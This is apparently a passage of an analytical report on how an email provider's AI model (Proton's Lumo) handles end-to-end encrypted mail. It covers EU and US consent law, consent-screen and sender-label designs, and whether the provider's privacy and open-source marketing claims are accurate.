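Asking everyone isn't practical. If Ben has 1,000 correspondents, Proton would have to write to all of them, and each would learn from the message that he uses Lumo.

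### Legal grounds under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and consent is one of six. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. According to Knodel and colleagues, European regulators don't accept consent as freely given if the company refuses the whole service to people who say no, or if it bundles consent with the general terms. Proton therefore couldn't treat Ben's acceptance of its mail terms as consent to Lumo.

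Proton may not need Ben's consent under the GDPR. The regulation also allows processing that is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, and Ben has asked for the summary. That basis doesn't cover Anna's data, because she has no contract with Proton for Lumo to process her messages in Ben's mailbox.

For Anna's data, the most plausible legal basis is "legitimate interests". Ben's wish to deal with his mail can count as one, but the processing must be necessary and Anna's own interests must not outweigh his. Regulators also consider what people reasonably expect, which counts against Proton here. It tells users that it can't read mail between them, so Anna has good reason not to expect one of its servers to decrypt hers. Proton has made no such promise to the dentist, who writes from Gmail.

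Health data is harder to justify processing because the regulation gives it extra protection, and legitimate interests are not enough. Proton would generally need explicit consent from the person concerned or one of a short list of exceptions, and none clearly fits Anna's email about her hospital stay. A strict reading would also cause trouble for any company that stores ordinary mail, so a court might well look for a way around it. Knodel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI processing of end-to-end encrypted data had not yet come up in any legal proceedings.

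Ben doesn't need Anna's permission under the GDPR to show her email to his sister, or to Lumo, because the law exempts purely personal or household activity. Its preamble gives correspondence as an example, but also says the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activity, so Proton can't rely on it. Ben couldn't rely on it either for mail belonging to a business he runs.

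### The rule against intercepting messages

The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, specifically protects private communications. Article 5(1) forbids anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages without "the consent of the users concerned". It makes exceptions for lawful surveillance and for the storage needed to deliver a message.

Knodel and colleagues found it unclear whether the directive, written for traditional telecoms companies, covers internet services such as WhatsApp. Since December 2020, however, the EU's telecoms code has counted messaging and email as electronic communications services, which brings them under the directive. Lawmakers evidently agree, because they have debated an exemption to let such services scan messages for child sexual abuse. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), its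 members voted in July to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". "Has been" seems to cover Anna's email even after Ben's laptop has decrypted it.

The directive is less clear about whose consent an assistant requires. "Users concerned" is plural, and Anna is a user too. Proton could reply that nobody intercepted her message, because it had already reached Ben, and that Ben then sent a new message to which only he and Proton are parties.

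The EU's data protection authorities didn't think the law was clear enough on this. In 2017, when the EU was planning to replace the directive, they asked for an explicit exception for services that people request for their own use, such as virtual assistants and translation. Only the person making the request would have had to consent. A later draft from the member states included a similar exception, as long as the processing did not harm other people's rights. But the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, so the exception never became law.

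Proton's argument is fairly strong when Ben chooses a message and asks about it. It is weaker when the assistant summarizes new mail every morning, because Proton's server may then process Anna's message before Ben has read it.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the EU's data laws. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the Parliament could start only once the Parliament had settled its own position, so the omnibus was still only a proposal (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The campaign group noyb says in its *Ranking* that it had analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone.

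Under the ePrivacy changes that White describes, companies would no longer need consent for cookies that are necessary for a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure. White mentions no change to the rule on intercepting messages.

The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, which might have let Proton argue that an email without names fell outside the law. The member states rejected that change. The Commission's original text would also recognise training or operating an AI system as a possible legitimate interest, except where another law explicitly requires consent. That would help Proton under the GDPR, but it would not settle whether the ePrivacy rule requires Anna's consent.

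### Notice and continued use in the United States

American law relies more on notice: a company publishes its terms, and people who dislike them can stop using the service or opt out of particular features. Knodel and colleagues explain that most courts treat privacy notices as valid contracts even though hardly anybody reads them. Courts also often treat continued use of a website or app as implied consent. So an American provider could announce in an updated policy that its assistant would process mail, and courts might find that customers who kept using their mailboxes had agreed. Some states are stricter. Colorado, for example, requires opt-in consent for sensitive data.

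A customer's continued use of a service can't count as consent from people who aren't customers. In a case against Google in California, people without Gmail accounts objected that it had scanned their messages to Gmail users to build advertising profiles. In 2013 the judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected Google's argument that people consent to such scanning just by emailing a Gmail user. Google's purpose was very different from Lumo's, however. Federal wiretap law generally requires only one party's consent, and Ben's request would probably provide it. California generally requires consent from everyone involved.

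### Off by default, with a separate question

Knodel and colleagues recommend that providers of end-to-end encrypted services generally leave an AI assistant off until the user turns it on. If the user does nothing, the encryption keeps working as before. The provider should ask for consent to the assistant separately from consent to the mail service, and for consent to train on the user's data separately from both. Each consent screen should state the main facts itself instead of leaving them to a linked policy.

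They also want the screen to tell Ben which data the provider will use, whether end-to-end encryption protects that data now, and how his answer would change that. He should know which features will still work if he opts out, and opting out should be as easy as opting in. They cite Meta's users in Brazil, who had to go through eight steps to reach the form for refusing AI training.

Providers also need to renew consent, because products change. Apple's AI features were off by default when they launched in iOS 18.1 but on by default by iOS 18.3. Someone who agreed to Lumo in 2025 agreed to a chatbot that couldn't open their mailbox. Knodel and colleagues ask providers to seek consent again after "reasonable periods of time" but don't specify how long. For mail, asking once a year and whenever the assistant gains a new kind of access seems sensible.

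Group consent is the least developed part of the recommendation. The recommendation calls for providers to explain how protection differs between individual and group settings, but it doesn't include a way to collect everyone's agreement.

### Why agreement may mean little

The same paper casts doubt on whether people can meaningfully consent at all. Reading the terms and privacy policies of every app a person uses would take hundreds of hours a year. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

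Short, frequent questions have the opposite problem, consent fatigue. People have limited attention, so the more requests they get, the less carefully they consider each one. Kiro's users approved 97% of their coding agent's requests, perhaps with little thought.

Even a careful reader may misjudge the risk. Knodel and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how much the law protects them and underestimate what small disclosures reveal over time. People also often don't act on the privacy concerns they express, so Ben's click on "Allow" is weak evidence that he is happy with the result.

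Relying on individual consent also leaves out the setting in which people share information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on the norms of that setting. Knodel and colleagues illustrate this with a child who has ADHD. A psychiatrist employed by the school might be expected to tell the child's teacher, but it would be a serious violation if a private psychiatrist did so. Likewise, Anna told Ben about her hospital stay so that he could look after her children. Using her email to plan his Thursday fits that purpose, but saving the details in Google Drive doesn't, even if Ben has agreed to it.

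One remedy is to give companies duties that apply whatever the user agrees to. In the legal scholar Daniel Solove's version, which he calls "murky consent", a click gives only weak permission, and the company must still be loyal to the user, respect reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. If such duties also covered correspondents, they would protect Anna better than another consent screen on Ben's laptop. But consent is still the main legal tool for giving people control over their data, and Knodel and colleagues think well-designed screens can make an important difference.

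### How often should the app ask?

Suppose Ben gets mail in 40 threads a week, asks Lumo ten questions about it and has a summary every morning.

| Design | How often Ben decides | What Lumo may open | Anna's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch for the mailbox | Once | Everything, including future mail | Lumo can open all her messages |
| Permission per thread | Up to 40 times a week | The threads he picks | Ben can leave hers out |
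| Permission per request | 17 times a week | The messages that match the request | Ben can remove hers if the app lists it |
| Sender's mark | Never | Everything that senders haven't closed | She decides |
| Employer's setting | Never | Whatever the administrator allows | Neither she nor Ben decides |

A single switch is convenient, but it covers messages from people Ben hasn't met yet. Asking permission for each thread suits email better because Ben can see who is taking part. The permission should lapse when someone new joins the thread, because Ben made his choice before that person had written anything in it.

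Apple has asked users for permission before its voice assistant, Siri, sends each question to ChatGPT. According to Knodel and colleagues, users can turn off this prompt, but a small banner still labels the answer as ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest also telling users that content sent to ChatGPT is no longer end-to-end encrypted. A banner shown afterwards can't undo the disclosure, but it may stop the user from repeating it.

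Lumo should probably request Ben's permission each time he asks it a question. That would mean ten prompts a week, few enough that he might read them. The morning summary runs unattended, so it needs a standing permission. He could limit that permission to senders he has chosen and exclude end-to-end encrypted mail.

### Advanced Chat Privacy on WhatsApp

All of those arrangements leave the decision to Ben, but WhatsApp gives the other people in a chat some say. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) announced a setting that blocks everyone in a chat from exporting it, downloading its media automatically or using its messages for AI features. A few days later, Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) listed this kind of control among the company's principles for AI on WhatsApp and committed Meta to letting people keep their most sensitive chats out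 of AI features.

Maldita.es' *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026) explains that Meta's AI gets only the chat messages that mention it or that someone shares with it. A setting stops the other participants from sharing the chat with Meta AI. The article rejects a widely shared warning that the AI can read every message in a chat unless somebody turns this setting on.

The setting applies equally to the person who turns it on. While it is active, nobody in the chat can have the AI summarise the conversation, according to heise online's *Meta is working on chat summaries and more privacy protection for WhatsApp*. It also blocks Side Chat, the feature for asking Meta's assistant privately about a conversation, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI*. WhatsApp disables Side Chat out of respect for the participants' choice,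 even though the feature runs on protected hardware. It also disables Side Chat in chats with disappearing messages.

The protection is easy to remove, however. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that the setting is off by default, must be turned on chat by chat, and disables only "some" Meta AI features. Any participant can switch it off unless a group's administrator has locked it, and one-to-one chats have no such lock. People can also still take screenshots and give them to any other chatbot. The setting therefore can't guarantee that "no one can take what is being said outside the chat", though WhatsApp wants users to feel more confident of this.

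Without the lock, Ben could turn off Advanced Chat Privacy to get a summary, so the setting works more like a request than a veto. Anna would see a notice in the chat if he did. With Lumo's mail connector, she would get no such notice.

### A sender's mark for email

Proton could offer something similar. Anna's app could add a hidden label to her message marking it as off limits to server-side AI, and Lumo Desktop could skip any message with that label. Proton makes the software at both ends, so it could enforce this between its own users and even make it the default. The label would also be a practical way to honour Anna's right to object under the GDPR. If Proton relies on legitimate interests to process her data, it must stop when she objects unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

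The label would be less reliable outside Proton. Do Not Track, a browser setting that let people ask websites not to track them, had little effect because most sites ignored it. Even among Proton users, someone might quote Anna's message in an unlabelled reply, so the app would have to look for her words there too.

A sender's veto can also be too broad. Ben might need help reading Anna's message because he has poor eyesight or doesn't know the language. The label should therefore stop models on servers from reading it but allow a model on his own laptop to do so.

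### When an employer decides

At work, an administrator may turn on an assistant for everybody. The employer can choose its mail software, but that choice doesn't count as the employees' consent under the GDPR. Regulators seldom accept consent from employees themselves either, because people can't easily refuse their employer. The employer generally needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interests, and must tell staff how it uses their data. It also can't claim the GDPR's exemption for personal activity.

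The omnibus could weaken employees' position further. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded this about employees' data protection rights in general. A better arrangement for an assistant would let the employer allow or block it, but leave each employee to decide whether to use it. Customers who write to the company would still depend on what it tells them and on which messages the assistant opens.

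### A screen for one request

A consent screen for one request can be short. The example below assumes that Ben's laptop has already searched his mail and that the model server is in Germany, as Lumo's privacy policy suggests. Anna's message starts unticked because it arrived end-to-end encrypted. Both buttons should be equally prominent, and Ben still gets something useful if he refuses.

> **Send 4 emails to Lumo?**
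>
> Your question: "When are my appointments this month?"
>
> **What Lumo will get:** your question and the text of these emails, without attachments.
>
> ☑ Dental practice (3 emails)
> ☑ Garage (1 email)
> ☐ Anna (1 email, end-to-end encrypted). If you tick this, a Proton server will decrypt it.
>
> **Where they will go:** a Proton server in Germany. Lumo will not use web search or other companies' services for this request.
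>
> **Who could read them:** Proton could technically read them while Lumo is working. Its policy is not to. A court could order Proton to keep a copy.
>
> **How long Proton keeps them:** the server deletes them after each answer. If you ask a follow-up question, your device will send them again. Your saved chat stays until you delete it, and only you can unlock it.
>
> This permission ends when you close the chat.
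>
> **[ Send 4 emails ]**  **[ Just show me the emails ]**

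## What can the provider truthfully claim?

A provider can admit on a consent screen that it could technically read the emails Ben is about to send. But most people choose a mail service long before they see such a screen, largely because of short advertising claims. Many of those claims describe stored mail, and adding an assistant can make them false.

### Five common claims

The table shows whether each of five typical claims holds and, if so, on what basis. "Mathematics" means the provider doesn't have the key, so the claim is true as long as the encryption is sound and the app on Ben's device works as described. "Hardware" means the claim depends on a chip resisting attack and on the program inside being safe. "Promise" means the provider could make the claim false by changing its own behaviour, probably without anyone outside noticing.

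| Claim | Mail never sent to an assistant | Mail sent for plaintext inference | Mail sent for inference in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We cannot read your stored mail" | True of the message text (mathematics) | Still true, but only of the stored copy (mathematics) | Still true, but only of the stored copy (mathematics) |
| "Only you can read your data" | True of stored files (mathematics); too broad for mail | False while the model is working | True of files if the protection holds (hardware); too broad for mail |
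| "Your chats are end-to-end encrypted" | True of messages between the provider's users (mathematics); false of mail from Gmail | False of the request; true of the saved history (mathematics) | False of the request; true of the saved history (mathematics) |
| "We keep no logs" | False, because mail servers record senders, recipients and times | Possibly true of the assistant (promise) | True of the assistant if its published code keeps none (hardware) |
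| "We have nothing to hand over" | False of account details; true of message text (mathematics) | False of account details; true of requests until a court orders copying (promise) | False of account details; true of requests if the protection holds (hardware) |

The first claim is true in every column because of the word "stored". The same word makes the claim easy to misuse, because a customer who reads it beside the assistant's button may assume it covers the message the assistant is about to summarise.

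"Only you can read your data" was never quite accurate for email, because the sender has a copy of the message and Proton can see the subject line. Proton also can't accurately call a request to the assistant "end-to-end encrypted", even if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), since Knodel and colleagues don't accept hardware as a substitute for encryption.

The last claim is false in all three columns. According to Lumo's privacy policy, Proton has the email address linked to each account and, for paying customers, the last four digits of a credit card. It also stores the encrypted chat history. Guests leave less data. A member of the Privacy Guides forum pointed out that people can use Lumo without an account, even through Tor, which hides their IP address. Proton would then have no name to hand over, although the guests' questions might reveal who they are.

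### Proton's wording for Lumo

Proton's longer descriptions of Lumo are its most accurate. In them, Proton admits that U2L is not end-to-end encryption (E2EE) in the regular sense and that the model receives readable text. In its privacy policy, last modified in May 2026, Proton says it encrypts saved chats after processing them and is then "not able to decrypt it anymore". The word "anymore" correctly implies that Proton could read the chats before encrypting them.

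Proton's shorter descriptions are less careful. In *AI that keeps your conversations private*, the company promises that "only you can decrypt your chats — not even Proton can read them". Just below, it explains that the server "decrypts the message temporarily to process it". Both statements can be true only if "chats" means saved chats, and a new customer has no reason to read it that way.

Several other claims need similar corrections.

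| Proton's wording | Where it appears | Why it is too broad | A more accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no system at Proton can ever read a Lumo conversational history" | Proton's security description | The model server reads an old chat again when the user continues it | "We can't read a saved chat unless you continue it" |
| "Your data isn't shared with advertisers, governments, or anyone else" | Lumo's public page | Proton obeys binding legal requests, and web search sends a simplified request to a partner | "We don't sell your chats. We share data for web searches and when the law requires it" |
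| "Lumo never uses your conversations to train or improve its models" | Proton's page on private conversations | Users can send feedback to help improve Apertus | "We don't train on your chats. You can choose to send feedback on Apertus" |

Proton can make short claims that are accurate. When it launched Lumo Desktop, it said that no one but the user can read "your chat history, not even Proton", according to Releasebot. That is true of the stored history.

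Proton's promise to disclose data only to the German authorities may also need updating. In the November announcement, Proton said that a new cluster of Nvidia chips was going live in Switzerland and that Swiss privacy law protected Lumo. If those chips process Lumo requests, a Swiss court could presumably order Proton to copy the requests.

### Does "nothing on our servers" refer only to guests?

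Lumo stores encrypted chat history on Proton's servers. The claim on its public page that "Lumo saves nothing on our servers" would be consistent with this if it applied only to guests, whose chats Lumo erases. Account holders can get similar treatment by turning on Ghost Mode, which Proton says leaves nothing "saved, synced, or stored anywhere" after the chat closes.

But Proton doesn't limit the claim to either group, and the claim is false for someone with an ordinary account. The claim appears in a general introduction to Lumo, and the next item on the page is about "your saved conversations", which guests don't have. An older copy of the page has the same wording, so this isn't a recent mistake.

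*Lumo privacy* contains the same contradiction. Proton tells Free and Plus users that "The only record of the conversation is on your device", then says in the next section that it syncs their history to its servers. It also says that Lumo stores no metadata about chats, such as timestamps, but according to the security description, the app encrypts conversation metadata for storage.

"Lumo saves nothing readable on our servers" would be a defensible promise, and it adds only the word "readable." The difference matters to Ben because anyone who gets his password can log in from anywhere and open the synced history. They couldn't do that if the only copy were on his laptop.

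### How much of Lumo is open source?

When Proton launched Lumo in July 2025, it advertised the assistant with the line "my code is fully open source". A customer couldn't find the code and asked for a link. According to the customer's Privacy Guides forum post, *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*, support staff eventually replied that the statement reflected "our long-term intention and the values we stand for", and not necessarily the situation at launch.

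Some forum members defended Proton, which often publishes a product's code some time after releasing it. Others replied that a company shouldn't advertise code as open before it is. The customer noted that the code for another new Proton app, Proton Authenticator, was available from the first day. Proton had also advertised openness in a chart comparing Lumo with its competitors.

In August, Proton published the code for Lumo's web, iPhone and Android apps with version 1.1 (Paul, *Proton releases Lumo 1.1 with faster & more accurate answers*). The release didn't satisfy the European Open Source AI Index, a university project that ranks AI models by how much their makers disclose. Dingemanse (2025) wrote there that Lumo was the least open "open" assistant the index had added.

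Proton's Lumo account replied on Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models", and that its privacy page lists them. The objection is reasonable, since an assistant that uses several models doesn't fit easily into a ranking of individual ones. Dingemanse accepted that Lumo might not be enough of a single system to belong in the index. But Proton had not published Lumo's system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or the method that decides which model answers a question, so, as Dingemanse pointed out, users couldn't know what they were getting.

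Proton has since published more code. Rudra reports that the part of Lumo Desktop that wraps the web app is on GitHub under an open-source licence. The server code is still the main gap. In its April 2026 review, Is It Really FOSS? also argued that some of Lumo's models are better described as "open-weights", because outsiders can download them but can't reproduce them from source. On 27 August, the index still listed Lumo last and gave its base model as "Undisclosed". That label is unfair to Proton, which names its current models, including Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.3 and Apertus 1.5.

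Proton nevertheless repeated in August 2026 that "Lumo's codebase is fully open source", according to Releasebot. It added that this lets anyone verify that its apps work as described. The claim about verification is reasonable for the apps, but "fully open source" is still too broad.

Publishing the server code would help researchers find mistakes, but a forum member asked how anyone would know that the server was running it. With plaintext inference, nobody outside the company could know. Proton also claims that open code lets people verify that it never trains on their data. A chatbot's code can't prove that, because a company could copy the data and train on it with a different program.

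### What Zoom claimed

The best-known American case about a false encryption claim involved the video-calling company Zoom. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption with 256-bit keys since at least 2016. Zoom made the claim in guides for healthcare customers, in a white paper and in replies to security questions.

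In fact, Zoom's servers held keys that could have decrypted its customers' meetings, and the company used weaker, 128-bit encryption. Only organisations that used a special product to host meetings on their own servers got end-to-end encryption. Zoom had also told customers that it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but some stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

When journalists questioned Zoom's E2EE claim in March 2020, the company said it had meant encryption between "Zoom end points", apparently counting its own servers as endpoints. It soon admitted that this wasn't the commonly accepted definition. Proton handled this much better, because it gave U2L encryption its own name.

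The FTC announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020 and finalised it in February 2021. Zoom paid no fine and didn't admit the allegations. It agreed not to misrepresent its privacy and security, to set up a full security programme and to review software updates for flaws before release. An independent assessor must check the programme every two years for 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave customers no compensation. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action that included complaints about its encryption claims.

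In the FTC's case, Zoom's claim of end-to-end encryption was false because Zoom could have listened to meetings, whether or not anyone there had. Likewise, Proton can't defend "not even Proton can read them" by showing that no employee has ever looked at a prompt.

### When is a claim misleading in law?

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is important enough to affect their decisions. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim about a product is important, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. An accurate explanation elsewhere doesn't necessarily excuse a false headline. The FTC can also act against foreign companies whose conduct harms Americans.

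Proton's best defence would be that it explains decryption in plain language, just below the claim that only the user can decrypt chats. That is much better than hiding the explanation in the terms of service. But a company that sells privacy would struggle to argue that its customers don't care who can read their messages.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. Article 6 covers false information and presentation likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must be likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. Article 7 covers important information a company leaves out or makes hard to find. So "we cannot read your stored mail" could be literally true and still mislead if Proton used it to sell a mail assistant without mentioning that the assistant's server can read what it receives.

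Under Article 12, authorities and courts can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims and treat the claims as false if it doesn't. This would matter most for the claim "we keep no logs", which Proton's customers can't check. For widespread infringements across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. The directive protects consumers, while separate rules cover misleading advertising to businesses. Swiss law also forbids companies from making false or misleading statements about their products.

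The FTC returned to encryption claims in August 2025, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Meta and Signal. He warned that a company may deceive Americans if it promises them encryption and then weakens it to satisfy a foreign government. A provider that told customers it had nothing to hand over could also be accused of deception if a court later made it copy their requests. It would be safer to tell customers from the start that a court could order this.

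In January 2026, WhatsApp users from several countries sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that it could read their messages despite promising E2EE. Meta denied this, and the users have to prove that hidden access exists. Proton has published how its server decrypts requests, so a case about Lumo's advertising would not need such proof and would instead be about what customers understood.

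### When should a provider qualify its E2EE claim?

Knodel and colleagues recommend that messaging providers make no "unqualified representations" of E2EE if a third party, including the provider itself, uses protected content by default in any conversation. This includes using the content to run or train an AI model. Under this recommendation, a company that turned on an assistant that reads plaintext by default only in group chats would have to qualify its general claim of E2EE, even if one-to-one chats stayed fully protected.

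Under this rule, Proton could probably keep its unqualified claim for mail between its own users, because Lumo's mail connector is off until somebody sets it up. But the rule depends on the default setting, so it doesn't help Anna much. She could read that her mail to Ben is end-to-end encrypted even though his morning summary sends every message she writes him to Proton's model server. According to Releasebot, after Ben sets up the connector, it is on in each of his Lumo conversations unless he turns it off.

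Proton should go further than the recommendation and add a sentence wherever it promises E2EE for mail: "The person you write to can share your message with our AI assistant, and our server will then decrypt it." People know that a recipient can forward an email, but they are much less likely to expect the recipient's assistant to send the text to the company that encrypted it.

### Two statements a provider could defend

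Both statements below assume that the assistant is off by default and that the provider doesn't use prompts for training. The second also assumes that the provider has published the server's source code and that users' devices check which program the server is running before sending anything. The first is for a provider that uses plaintext inference.

> **Can we read what you send to the assistant?**
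>
> We can't decrypt the text of the emails and files stored in your account. When you use the assistant, your device decrypts the messages it needs and sends them to our server. These may include messages that other people sent you with end-to-end encryption. Our server has this text unencrypted while it prepares an answer, so we could technically read it. Our policy is not to look at it, keep it or train AI models on it, but you can't check that we follow it. A court could order us to copy your future requests. We store your chat history in a form that only you can unlock, but if you continue an old chat, your device sends it to our server again. We also have your account details and records of who emailed you and when, and we hand these over when the law requires it.

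A provider that uses TEEs can promise more about processing, but it should still explain how the protection could fail.

> **Can we read what you send to the assistant?**
>
> We can't decrypt the text of the emails and files stored in your account. When you use the assistant, your device first checks that a protected area of our server is running a program whose code we have published. It then decrypts the messages it needs and sends them to that area, where the program deletes your text after each answer. The hardware is designed to stop our staff and anyone who breaks into our network from reading your text. This setup is not end-to-end encryption. A flaw in the chip or the program could expose your messages, and someone with physical access to the server, including us, might be able to get around the protection. We store your chat history in a form that only you can unlock. We also have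 your account details and records of who emailed you and when, and we hand these over when the law requires it.
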